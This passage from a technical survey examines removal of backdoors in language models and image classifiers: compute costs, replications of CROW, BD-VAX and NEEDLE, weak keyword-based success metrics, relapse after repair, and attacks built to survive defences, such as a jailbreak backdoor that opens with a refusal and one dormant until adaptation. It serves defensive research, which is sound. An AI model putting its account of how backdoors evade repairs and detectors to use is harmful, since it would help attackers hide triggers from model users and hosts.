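NEEDLE does no training, but it doesn't necessarily take less arithmetic than fine-tuning. In the smaller Gemma model, it edits 23 of the 34 layers and recalculates the activations after each edit. If the software restarts from the first layer each time and stops at the layer it is about to edit, the 23 edits add up to about 16 full runs of the model, or 31 operations per weight for each token, compared with 30 for five epochs of fine-tuning. Software that saves each layer's output and continues from there would need only about two runs. Either way, NEEDLE avoids the extra memory that training requires.

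### A worked example with 70 billion weights

Suppose a defender fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight model on 200 examples of 500 tokens each for five epochs. The model processes

200 × 500 × 5 = 500,000 tokens

and the training takes

6 × 70 billion × 500,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations per second. At 3 × 10¹⁴, a more realistic speed for training, the job would take one H100 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes.

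One processor can't hold the model during training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Each weight usually takes two bytes, and its gradient takes another two. The standard training procedure also keeps two running averages for every weight, which it uses to set the size of the next change. These averages, called the optimiser state, typically take eight bytes per weight. The total is 12 bytes per weight, plus the activations stored during training.

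| Model | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Total | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 3 GB | 3 GB | 12 GB | 18 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 GB | 64 GB | 96 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 140 GB | 560 GB | 840 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 2,000 GB | 8,000 GB | 12,000 GB | 150 |

The defender in this example needs at least eleven processors, which would finish the arithmetic in about a minute. Just reading the model file from disk at two gigabytes per second would take 70 seconds.

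A LoRA adapter avoids most of this memory use, because training needs gradients and optimiser state only for the added weights. For a 70-billion-weight Llama, a small adapter has about 100 million weights and needs less than two gigabytes for training. The model's own weights still take 140 gigabytes, so training just about fits on two processors.

Memory probably also influenced which models Iwahana and colleagues tested. They used LoRA on models with seven or eight billion weights but switched to a model with 1.5 billion to train every weight, citing limited computing resources. Methods that reset or retrain weights throughout the model, such as the whole-model version of BD-VAX, can't always save memory by using an adapter like LoRA.

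### Testing and repeated trials

After the repair, the defender has to check that the model still works. Li and Kim used eleven benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science, instruction-following and safety, as well as coding for the code attacks. Suppose that a modest set of tests has 20,000 questions and that the model processes 500 tokens for each. For the 70-billion-weight model, this takes

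2 × 70 billion × 10 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

almost seven times as many as the training. The real gap is probably larger, because a model writes its answers one token at a time and its processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

The defender also has to choose settings. Li and Kim varied the share of channels that BD-VAX resets in the 7B model from 1% to 6%. The insult backdoor still worked 6% of the time at 1%, and 2.5% of the time at 3%. Beyond 3%, resetting more channels mostly made the model less accurate. They found that the best share differs between models and tasks, so a defender would have to repeat the comparison. Each new share requires another repair and more tests, but not another twelve training runs.

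With ten settings, the worked example comes to

10 × (2.1 × 10¹⁷ + 1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about 15 processor-hours instead of 12 minutes.

For small models, finding good settings can also take much longer than the repair. To choose where BEEAR should add its shift, Zeng and colleagues ran it at 31 layers in each of eight models, for a total of 248 runs. If each run took 0.1 hours, the comparison took about 25 hours, longer than the slowest search for trigger strings.

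### Paying at every use

A defence that runs a second model, such as CleanGen, needs no repair but adds to the cost of every answer. If the second model also has 70 billion weights, checking one token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ additional operations. The checks catch up with the single fine-tuning run after

2.1 × 10¹⁷ / 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 1.5 million tokens,

or 3,000 answers of 500 tokens. They catch up with all ten trials, tests included, after about 230,000 answers. A smaller second model would postpone both points. For a company with many users, a repair is therefore much cheaper, provided that it works. For someone who uses the model occasionally, the checks cost less, but the second model needs its own memory.

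### The cost to a host

A host that wanted to treat every upload would have to repeat the computation for each one. For a hypothetical 100,000 uploads with seven billion weights each, BEEAR would keep an eight-processor server busy for 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, if its 0.1 hours per model is elapsed time. Searching for trigger strings instead would take up to 2.27 million hours, or 259 years.

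BD-VAX comes out close to BEEAR. With five epochs per run and 500 tokens per example, each upload requires the model to process 23 million tokens:

6 × 7 billion × 23 million ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

At the speed assumed earlier, this takes about 0.9 processor-hours, so treating all the uploads would take the same server about 15 months. Planting backdoors for three kinds of behaviour would nearly triple the time. NEEDLE can't be used this way because the host would first have to find a trigger for each model.

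A large company could afford these sums. The BEEAR run would take less than two weeks on 40 servers. Testing each model before and after treatment would add roughly a third to the 80,000 processor-hours, and storing the repaired copies separately would take 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). But the host would also need suitable behaviour sets for models with very different purposes, and someone would have to examine the models that came out worse.

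Comparing each upload with its declared base model takes far less computing. The host reads two 14-gigabyte files, which takes 14 seconds at two gigabytes per second. One ordinary machine could compare 100,000 uploads in about 16 days. The host could then use its processor time on the files with unusually large changes.

### Retraining from scratch

A developer could also discard the model and train a new one. A common rule of thumb is to pretrain on about 20 tokens for every weight, which for 70 billion weights means 1.4 trillion tokens:

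6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

Retraining would take 2.8 million times as much computing as the single fine-tuning run and about 37,000 times as much as the ten trials with their tests. At the same speed as before, it would take more than 500,000 processor-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 processors. Developers often use more text than the rule suggests, which increases the computing in proportion. Retraining helps only if the developer removes the poisoned documents first, or the new model would learn the same backdoor.

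Repair takes so much less computing than retraining that even a very inefficient repair is worth trying first. The difference also gives a developer who can't tell whether a repair worked a strong financial reason to assume it did.

### Models larger than those tested

The largest models in these removal experiments appear to be Llamas with 70 billion weights, on which researchers tried pirate training and DeCNIP. They have mostly tried the methods in the table on much smaller models.

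The leading developers generally don't publish the size of their models, but a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop them from removing a backdoor. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on the same 200 examples would take 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than three processor-hours. Holding the model during training would take 150 processors, a small number for a company that pretrained it on thousands.

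It is much less clear whether the settings carry over to larger models. BD-VAX needed different settings for the two sizes of Llama, and two sizes are too few to extrapolate to a model many times larger. BEEAR worked best at layers 9 to 12 of 32. In a model with 100 layers, the best layers might have the same numbers, be the same fraction of the way through, or neither.

Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but each expert processes only a small part of the defender's data. If a trigger's tokens go to experts that the clean examples rarely reach, a few hundred examples might barely change the weights responsible for the backdoor. The main experiments on BEEAR, BD-VAX, NEEDLE and the dummy backdoor did not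 include a mixture-of-experts model.

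## Do the defences still work when others test them, and what do they cost the model?

Several defences work far less well when other researchers test them than in their inventors' own tests. When Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four rival defences, an average of 5% to 69% of attacks still succeeded against the rivals, depending on the method and the model. The damage a defence does to the model is also harder to judge from published tables than it appears, because a benchmark score after a repair reflects the effects of both the attack and the repair.

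### Four rival methods on two models

The comparison used the two small models and six backdoors from NEEDLE's main tests. For each backdoor, Kim and colleagues gave the repaired model 200 prompts containing the trigger. The table shows the remaining attack success rates, averaged over the two triggers.

| Defence | Model | Insults | Refusals | Key in code | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
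| Clean fine-tuning | Gemma | 11% | 100% | 96.5% | 69% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Qwen | 2% | 96% | 99% | 65% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | Gemma | 0% | 0.5% | 88% | 29% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | Qwen | 0.5% | 0.5% | 88% | 30% |
| CROW | Gemma | 1% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| CROW | Qwen | 5.5% | 93% | 91% | 63% |
| BD-VAX | Gemma | 8% | 84% | 21% | 38% |
| BD-VAX | Qwen | 1% | 29% | 53.5% | 28% |

Few of the individual results are close to the averages in the last column. After clean fine-tuning, Gemma's backdoors still worked 69% of the time on average, but one insult backdoor had disappeared, the other worked 22.5% of the time, and the refusal and code backdoors all worked at least 95% of the time. CROW nearly cleaned Gemma but left the refusal and code backdoors almost intact in Qwen, which is the same size and was given the same attacks.

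The insult backdoors were the easiest to remove in almost every test, possibly because of how the researchers built the others. They trained the insult backdoors on 1,000 examples from a public collection. For refusals, they used 3,000 examples, including harmful requests that contained the trigger and still got an ordinary refusal, so that the model learned to separate the attacker's refusal from its own. For code, they taught the model to react only when a trigger and a coding request appeared together. A backdoor with such a precise condition may be less likely to fade during training on everyday prompts, but the paper doesn't test this.

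### Why the same method gets different scores

CROW is the best case to study because two groups tested it on the same models with similar backdoors. Li and Kim followed the test procedure of Min and colleagues, who invented CROW. Before the defence, the two groups' attack success rates were within six percentage points of each other in every row below, but after CROW they were far apart.

| Model | Target behaviour | CROW, tested by Min and colleagues | CROW, tested by Li and Kim |
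|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insults the user | 0.5% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuses the request | 5% | 51% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insults the user | 2% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refuses the request | 7% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Insults the user | 2% | 40% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Inserts a line of code | 1% | 24% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Inserts a line of code | 3% | 25% |

Li and Kim attribute much of the gap to the learning rate. Min and colleagues used 0.001, which Li and Kim consider unusually high for training an adapter. To treat all methods alike, Li and Kim used 0.0002 for adapters and 0.00001 for whole models. They list CROW under whole-model training, so they apparently ran it at a hundredth of the rate Min and colleagues used. They also report that plain fine-tuning at 0.001, on the same data, weakened the backdoors considerably, but they give no figures.

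The learning rate is part of the method, so a defender can use a high one if it works and doesn't ruin the model. Kim and colleagues ran CROW at 0.001. It worked on Gemma but badly damaged the model's abilities, and it failed on Qwen's refusal and code backdoors. For refusals, they set α, the weight of CROW's consistency loss, to 5.5, whereas Min and colleagues had needed 11. That may explain some of the 93% left in Qwen. It wouldn't explain the failure on code backdoors, because Min and colleagues also used 5.5 for those.

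BD-VAX also did worse in other researchers' tests. When its inventors, Li and Kim, repaired only the adapter, about 11% and 13% of refusal attacks still worked in two Llama models. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, 84% still worked in Gemma and 29% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues reset 35% of the adapter's MLP channels in both models, the share that Li and Kim had chosen for the smaller Llama, although Li and Kim warn that the best share varies. The planted backdoors also had triggers and targets unlike those of the real attacks. In Li and Kim's own tests, planting only insult backdoors had also left most refusal attacks working, so the poor result on Gemma is roughly what a defender who doesn't know the target behaviour should expect.

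Simple methods vary just as much. Fine-pruning left at most 12% of attacks working in the CleanGen tests of Li, Xu and colleagues. In the whole-model tests of Li and Kim, it left 11% and 18% of insult attacks working in the two Llama models, and 46% and 62% of refusal attacks. Rounding every weight to four bits, which people normally do to save memory, cut refusals in Llama-2-7B from 82% to 44%, a better result than Li and Kim got from CROW. But the rounding did not restore the helpfulness that a model had lost in an attack.

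Researchers also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, often for good technical reasons. Kim and colleagues found that when the target behaviour was a refusal, their usual way of measuring the backdoor's direction mostly picked up refusal. For those attacks, they instead measured the activations over the same ordinary answer with and without the trigger in the prompt. They made no comparable adjustment to the rival methods. Li and Kim likewise adjusted BD-VAX for each model.

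Inventors' results show roughly what a method can do after someone has tuned it by measuring attack success, while competitors' results show what it does with borrowed settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success and has to borrow settings too, so competitors' results are usually the better forecast. Only NEEDLE's inventors have tested it so far.

### What the attack success rate misses

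The attack success rate usually records only whether certain words appear in the answer, which is a much narrower test than whether the backdoor is gone. Kim and colleagues counted an insult attack as successful if the answer contained "stupid", "Negative" or one of three other phrases, so a repaired model that called the user an idiot would pass. For refusals, the list included "sorry" and "will not", so a helpful answer containing the words "this will not work" would count as a successful attack. The code test looked for the exact secret key, so a model that inserted a slightly different key would pass.

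In May 2026, a researcher measured how much this matters by reproducing two published removal methods and reading the answers more closely. Both methods first find the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. One method then disables those heads, while the other adds up their average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracts the total from the activations at one layer. The backdoor made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

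The original test counted only that exact sentence. The new one used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort each answer as good, strange (suitable but with irrelevant additions or small slips), wrong, or refused. A manual check of 280 answers found that Gemini was right about 95% of the time, similar to the human's accuracy.

| Method | Model | Apparent success | Success after sorting the answers |
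|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling heads | Llama-2-7B | 30% | 1% |
| Subtracting the total | Llama-2-7B | 95% | 46% |
| Subtracting the total | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 28% |

Disabling heads in Llama mostly changed the wording of the refusal. In 58 of 256 answers, the model wrote some variation of "We are sorry", which the original test counted as a cure. For the subtraction method, the new test calculates how many good answers the trigger still costs:

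remaining effect = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share of good answers without the trigger)

In Llama, 30.5% of answers to triggered prompts were good after the repair, compared with 65.6% when there was no trigger. The remaining effect is 1 − 30.5/65.6, or 54%, so the repair was 46% successful by this measure. The measure also counts damage the repair did to the answers, so a low score doesn't always mean the backdoor survived.

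The choice of test also affected the choice of settings. By the exact-sentence count, layer 20 was the best place for the subtraction in Llama, so a defender who tuned the method by attack success would have picked it. But subtracting there taught the model a new way to refuse, and 69.5% of all its answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20.

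Disabling heads also harmed answers to ordinary prompts. In both models, this harm began before the backdoor started to weaken or at the same point. The researcher concluded that no setting in either model weakened the backdoor without this harm. These results cover two methods and one fixed refusal, so they don't show that every published success rate is inflated by as much. A keyword list that includes "sorry" would have caught most of the reworded refusals.

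### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of damage is the change in benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues report it as a relative loss, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as 10%, and average it over five tests. By this measure, CROW lowered Gemma's scores by 14.8% and Qwen's by 4.5%. A defender who tested only general knowledge would have missed nearly all of the damage to Gemma. Averaged over the six backdoored models, its score fell from 71% to 43% on following instructions and from 68% to 46% on school mathematics, but only from 57% to 55% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

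The other three rival defences appeared to improve the models. BD-VAX raised the average scores by 1.6% for Gemma and 3.9% for Qwen, and both kinds of fine-tuning produced smaller gains. The insult attacks had lowered the models' scores, and further training on good answers probably recovered some of that loss.

A second measure is how often the model answers harmful requests. Kim and colleagues gave each model 749 harmful prompts and used a classifier to judge the answers. After CROW, Gemma gave harmful answers 19.8 percentage points more often on average. In the model with a refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", the rate rose from 7% to 42%. Overwrite fine-tuning removed Qwen's refusal backdoors almost completely, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers, from 4% to 23% in one model and from 1% to 19% in the other. The fine-tuning examples all showed the model answering the request,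 so it may have learned to refuse less in general.

These changes are hard to compare because the models gave harmful answers at very different rates before any repair. The two Gemma models with insult backdoors answered 48% and 64% of the harmful prompts, while those with refusal backdoors answered 7% and 4%. NEEDLE reduced Qwen's harmful answers by 3.7 points on average, but only because one insult model improved by 28.5 points. The rate rose by an average of 1.2 points in the other five.

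The third measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word before and after the repair. If P is the original model and P′ the repaired one, then

KL(P ‖ P′) = sum over words v of P(v) · log( P(v) / P′(v) )

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "a" a probability of 0.1 as the next word, and that the repaired model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

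0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

Both models would still most likely write "Paris", so a test that counts right answers might show no change. KL divergence detects the shift because it compares the models' probabilities.

Kim and colleagues averaged this divergence over the words of the original model's answers to 200 prompts without a trigger. The rival defences averaged between 0.38 and 0.73, while NEEDLE averaged 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen. A large value means the model has changed, but not necessarily that it has got worse. BD-VAX had the highest divergence in both models and the best benchmark scores. Because the divergence is measured from the backdoored model, undoing the attacker's damage to ordinary answers would also raise it.

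### The cost to a model that was never poisoned

All three measures start from the poisoned model, so they can't separate the cost of the repair procedure from the state in which the attack left the model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose a control for image classifiers. They train a twin of the poisoned model with the same data, settings and random seed but practically no poison, then apply the same defence to it. What the twin loses is the tare, after the weight of a container that a scale subtracts:

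reported cost = accuracy of the poisoned model − its accuracy after the defence

tare = accuracy of the twin − its accuracy after the defence

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defences on image classifiers. Its software doesn't allow zero poisoned pictures, so the twins had up to ten, and a twin was accepted only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time. The table gives averages over eleven runs for CIFAR-10 classifiers with a simple trigger. The figures are in percentage points of accuracy, and a negative cost is a gain.

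| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Distillation (NAD) | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Unlearning (SAU) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| Unlearning (I-BAU) | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Neuron masking (ANP) | 6.50 | 2.49 |

Fine-pruning seemed to leave accuracy intact, but it lowered a clean model's accuracy by about one point. SAU and I-BAU also reduced accuracy more in the clean models than in the poisoned ones. The clean models had started about two points higher, so they had more accuracy to lose. ABL lowered the clean models' accuracy by 33 points.

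The tare is important to a host that treats every upload without knowing which ones contain a backdoor. If a share p of the models has one, Xu and colleagues give the expected cost as

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

If one model in a thousand were backdoored, applying I-BAU to all of them would lower accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, almost exactly the loss on clean models, although a table of results on poisoned models would list a loss of 3.85 points.

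A defence can even improve a model that was undertrained to begin with. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, the configuration sets the learning rate to fall only after training has ended, so the models are undertrained and fine-tuning improves them whether or not they contain a backdoor. When Xu and colleagues changed only that setting for one of these attacks, the average tare of three defences went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. When they gave the faulty setting to a properly trained attack, a loss of 0.50 became a gain of 2.08. Of the 48 papers on defences that they read in full, two relied on such undertrained models to claim that a defence caused no loss.

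The gains from fine-tuning in the language-model comparison may have a similar explanation. Li and Kim give some support for this. In their tests, Llama-2-7B averaged 66.3% on eight benchmarks before the insult attack and 62.8% after it, and fine-pruning brought the average back to 66.3%. They didn't apply the defences to the clean model, so the effect of the defences alone on its scores remains unknown. A researcher who plants the backdoors could make such a twin with one more fine-tuning run.

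How much a defence harms a model without a backdoor also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered such models' performance by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Differences in harm between papers may therefore reflect only the amount of clean data. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, CROW and both kinds of fine-tuning used 100 clean examples, while BD-VAX used up to 3,200.

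Xu and colleagues draw no conclusions about language models. Subtracting the poisoned model's initial shortfall from a defence's reported performance loss doesn't isolate the loss caused by removing the backdoor, because the remainder depends on why the poisoned model started lower. The subtraction also doesn't change which defence comes out best against a given attack, because every defence starts from the same poisoned model.

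A defender can't make a twin without knowing which examples the attacker poisoned, but they could estimate its accuracy after a defence by running the defence on a similar clean model. For four defences whose results varied little between runs, these estimates were off by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For the other four, the average error was between 1.6 and 6.8 points, as large as many of the accuracy losses the defences caused.

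### Checking a repair without the trigger

Without knowing the trigger, a defender can measure all of this damage but not whether the repair worked. After CROW, the Qwen models with refusal backdoors answered ordinary prompts almost as before, with a KL divergence of about 0.04, yet the trigger still worked 93% of the time. A good repair should also change these answers very little, so a small change doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. The accidental trigger rate doesn't help either, since it averaged less than 2% before any repair.

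A backdoor that the defender plants is still the most informative substitute. In tests of BD-VAX across different insult attacks, it was fairly good evidence about other triggers for the same behaviour.

Removing a planted backdoor is poor evidence that a repair also removes backdoors with other behaviours. Suppose a defender tested a repair of Qwen with an insult backdoor. By Kim and colleagues' figures, BD-VAX would pass with at most 2% of the insult attacks still working, although it left 74% of the attacks that insert a secret key after "BadMagic". Clean fine-tuning would also pass, with at most 3.5% of the insult attacks still working, although it left 99% of the code attacks. These backdoors were in separate copies of the model, so the figures only approximate what would happen with both in one model. They suggest that insults, the example most often planted, are about the weakest test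 available.

Testing a defence on one hard-to-remove behaviour isn't enough, because which behaviour is hardest to remove depends on the model and the method. After BD-VAX, the most persistent behaviour was refusing in Gemma and inserting code in Qwen. The defender should therefore plant several behaviours, including the ones that would do the most harm, and judge the repair by the worst result. They should do this in a copy of the suspicious model, since CROW's results on Gemma did not predict its results on Qwen. Even then, the test covers only behaviours the defender thought of.

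Rerunning BEEAR's search or Microsoft's trigger scanner on the repaired model gives weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because either can miss a backdoor that still works. Several checks that agree are more reassuring than any one of them, as long as they don't all depend on the same guess about the target behaviour.

A defender who doesn't know the attack success rate also does more damage to the model when repairing it. ANP masks a number of neurons that depends on a threshold, which BackdoorBench picks by measuring attack success on test pictures. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a real defender could follow, the accuracy loss from ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points for one attack and from 1.78 to 6.79 for another. Published accuracy losses are probably also too low for any method whose inventors chose its settings by watching the attack success rate.

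## Does removal last, and does it hold against an attacker who prepared for it?

Removal often doesn't last. Even after a repaired model stops responding to its trigger, it can relearn the backdoor much faster than a model that never had one. Some attackers also design backdoors with the published defences in mind, and these can survive every standard repair unless the defender knows something specific about the attack.

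### How a removed backdoor comes back

Early results on image classifiers were encouraging. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) concluded that fine-tuning, which many users do anyway when they adapt a model, easily removes backdoors. Two years later, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, asked whether a low attack success rate after a repair means that the backdoor is gone. (They are a different group from the inventors of CROW.)

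Researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and repaired the models with five published methods. All five cut the attack success rate to a very low level. The researchers then trained each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, nearly all of them clean. The few others carried the trigger and the attacker's label, and they numbered less than 1% of the poisoned pictures in the original attack. If the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 pictures, that would be fewer than 25.

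The backdoor came back whichever method had removed it. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP, which masks neurons, and about 85% for FST, a fine-tuning method. Clean models given the same extra training kept a low attack success rate, so those few pictures were not enough to plant a new backdoor, and the repaired models must have kept part of the original backdoor.

One repair did last. The defender knew the trigger and fine-tuned the model on triggered pictures with their correct labels, which is the image version of overwrite fine-tuning. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, the attack success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the extra training.

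To bring a backdoor back this way, an attacker has to get a few examples into the model's later training data. This could plausibly happen to a developer who keeps fine-tuning on data from contractors or users. Freezing the repaired model doesn't fully protect against an attacker either. Min, Qin and colleagues found that specially altered pictures could reactivate the backdoor without any change to the weights, raising the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. Pictures prepared against one repair method worked less well on models repaired with another, with an average attack success rate of 32%.

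They left language models to future work. The closest evidence for those models is the pirate training described earlier. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, even though that training contained no triggered examples. In this respect, the language model's repair was even less durable.

### Moving the model away from its backdoored version

To explain why only one repair lasted, Min, Qin and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. If W₀ are the backdoored weights and W₁ the repaired ones, the mixture is

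W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the repair that used the real trigger, the backdoor stayed off until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored model. For the other repairs, the attack success rate was already above 20% at some mixtures with nearly equal shares of the two models. Those repairs had stopped at the first point where the trigger failed, which was still close to the backdoored model.

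Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), trains the model to behave well even after a step back towards the backdoored version. At each training step it calculates the loss at slightly different weights,

W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

and uses the result to update W. The setting ρ is the length of the step back. Since the real trigger is unknown, the defender trains on clean pictures together with pictures that carry a trigger reconstructed by an existing method, BTI. Training on the same reconstructed triggers without the step back gave a repair that didn't last.

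On CIFAR-10, PAM left average attack success rates of between 3.7% and 5.0% after the extra training, depending on the classifier and the amount of poison. Min, Qin and colleagues report an average of 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, with 14% for one attack, although they also write that the average stays below 4.5% on all three of their datasets. Accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10, in line with the loss they describe, but by nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet, from 73.1% to 68.2%.

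They also used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. For real use, they suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy on clean images stays above a fixed level, such as 92%. A defender can follow this rule without the trigger, and they report that results depend little on ρ above 0.3.

### Unlearning the poisoned data

A developer who has found the poisoned examples could try to remove their influence through machine unlearning, which aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without them, using much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy requests, but they often mention poisoned data as another use.

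Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used in the original training. They used an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In the backdoor test on GPT-2, poisoned reviews taught the model to give the attacker's verdict whenever a certain word appeared. None of the methods matched retraining on this test, and none removed the effects of every kind of poison.

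The results also varied by task. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. When the poison was meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Plain training on the remaining clean data worked best against that kind of poison, reaching about 87% accuracy compared with 89% for retraining, but it usually failed against targeted poison.

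Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on much simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more training than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data can't move them back. The second explanation fits much of the evidence on clean fine-tuning. It may also explain why training on triggered inputs with correct answers works so much better, since those examples move the weights along the direction that the attacker used.

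Usually the developer won't have found all the poisoned data, and then retraining from scratch fails too. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) proposes a method for this case, which extends SSD, one of the eight methods in the test above, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that even when the developer has identified all the poisoned data, success varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

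An attacker can also prepare for unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that carefully chosen poisoned data can make some unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees run much more slowly. The guarantees still hold, but the defender no longer saves the computation that was the reason for not retraining.

### Backdoors that look like safe behaviour

Many repairs for language models, including BEEAR, rely on a difference in how the model answers harmful requests. Without the trigger it refuses, and with the trigger it starts by complying. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, tested an attack that removes this difference by making the answer to a triggered request also open with a refusal, with the harmful part coming later.

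The table shows attack success rates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 208 harmful requests, for an ordinary backdoor and for the prepared one.

| Defence | Ordinary backdoor | Prepared backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 clean examples | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| BEEAR | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| CROW | 7.2% | 96.6% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights (Wanda) | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| Adding randomness to word choice | 88.5% | 99.5% |
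| Rounding weights to four bits | 97.1% | 99.5% |

The first three defences nearly eliminated the ordinary backdoor but barely weakened the prepared one. A likely reason is that the model with the prepared backdoor already opens with a refusal, so training it to do so changes little. The choice of settings can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran CROW at a twentieth of its inventors' learning rate, but that rate was enough against the ordinary backdoor. Using a larger model didn't help the defender either. In a 70-billion-weight Llama, the prepared backdoor worked 93% of the time before the fine-tuning and 96% afterwards.

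A seventh defence, BEAT, tries to detect triggered prompts while the model is in use by examining the first tokens of its answers. It detected none when it examined 10 to 20 tokens. With 30 tokens it caught 98%, but only when the requests used for checking came from the same collection as the attacker's training data. With requests from another collection, it caught almost nothing until it examined 50 tokens, and then it flagged 23% of triggered prompts and 23% of inputs to a clean model.

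Harsher treatment did remove the backdoor, but it also greatly weakened the model's other abilities. The next table adds MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions.

| Treatment | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.5 | 74.9 |
| Clean fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 98.1% | 42.3 | not reported |
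| Clean fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8 | not reported |
| Clean fine-tuning, 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1 | not reported |
| Pruning 50% of the weights | 0.9% | 21.8 | not reported |
| Defender knows the exact opening refusal | 4.3% | 42.9 | 60.6 |
| Defender also knows the trigger | 0.0% | 42.2 | 53.2 |

Seven epochs of fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but a defender who can't measure the attack success rate would have no reason to train that long. They would see the model losing ability from the first epochs and would probably stop at three, when the backdoor still worked almost every time.

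In the last two rows, the defender trained the model to keep refusing after the opening refusal. This made the biggest difference to the attack success rate, with a tolerable loss of knowledge. The MMLU-Pro scores are close to the 42.3 measured after three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, so most of that loss seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. The drop in instruction following is more serious, and it was larger when the defender knew more.

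Zhang and colleagues gave this defender the exact wording of the refusal, which a real defender wouldn't have. A real defender could collect the refusals that the suspicious model gives to harmful requests without a trigger and train it to stop after each one. That would help if the attacker had used the same wording, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't test a roughly correct guess at the wording, or methods that start by finding the trigger, such as Microsoft's scanner. The zero in the last row suggests that finding the trigger is still useful even against this kind of attack.

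### A backdoor that waits for the model to be adapted

An attacker can also take away the defender's chance to test the model at the right time by keeping the backdoor inactive until the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (2026) studies this attack on backbone models, which are general image models that other people download and adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor activates only when the user has adapted the model through prompt learning and the trigger is in the picture. Prompt learning takes little compute. It trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

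Before adaptation, the trigger achieves nothing. In one test it succeeded 0.10% of the time, exactly as often as in a clean model. After adaptation it succeeded about 99% of the time, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes how six published defences did:

- Neural Cleanse and ABS, which look for signs of a trigger, passed all six poisoned models as clean.
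- MNTD, another detector, caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones.
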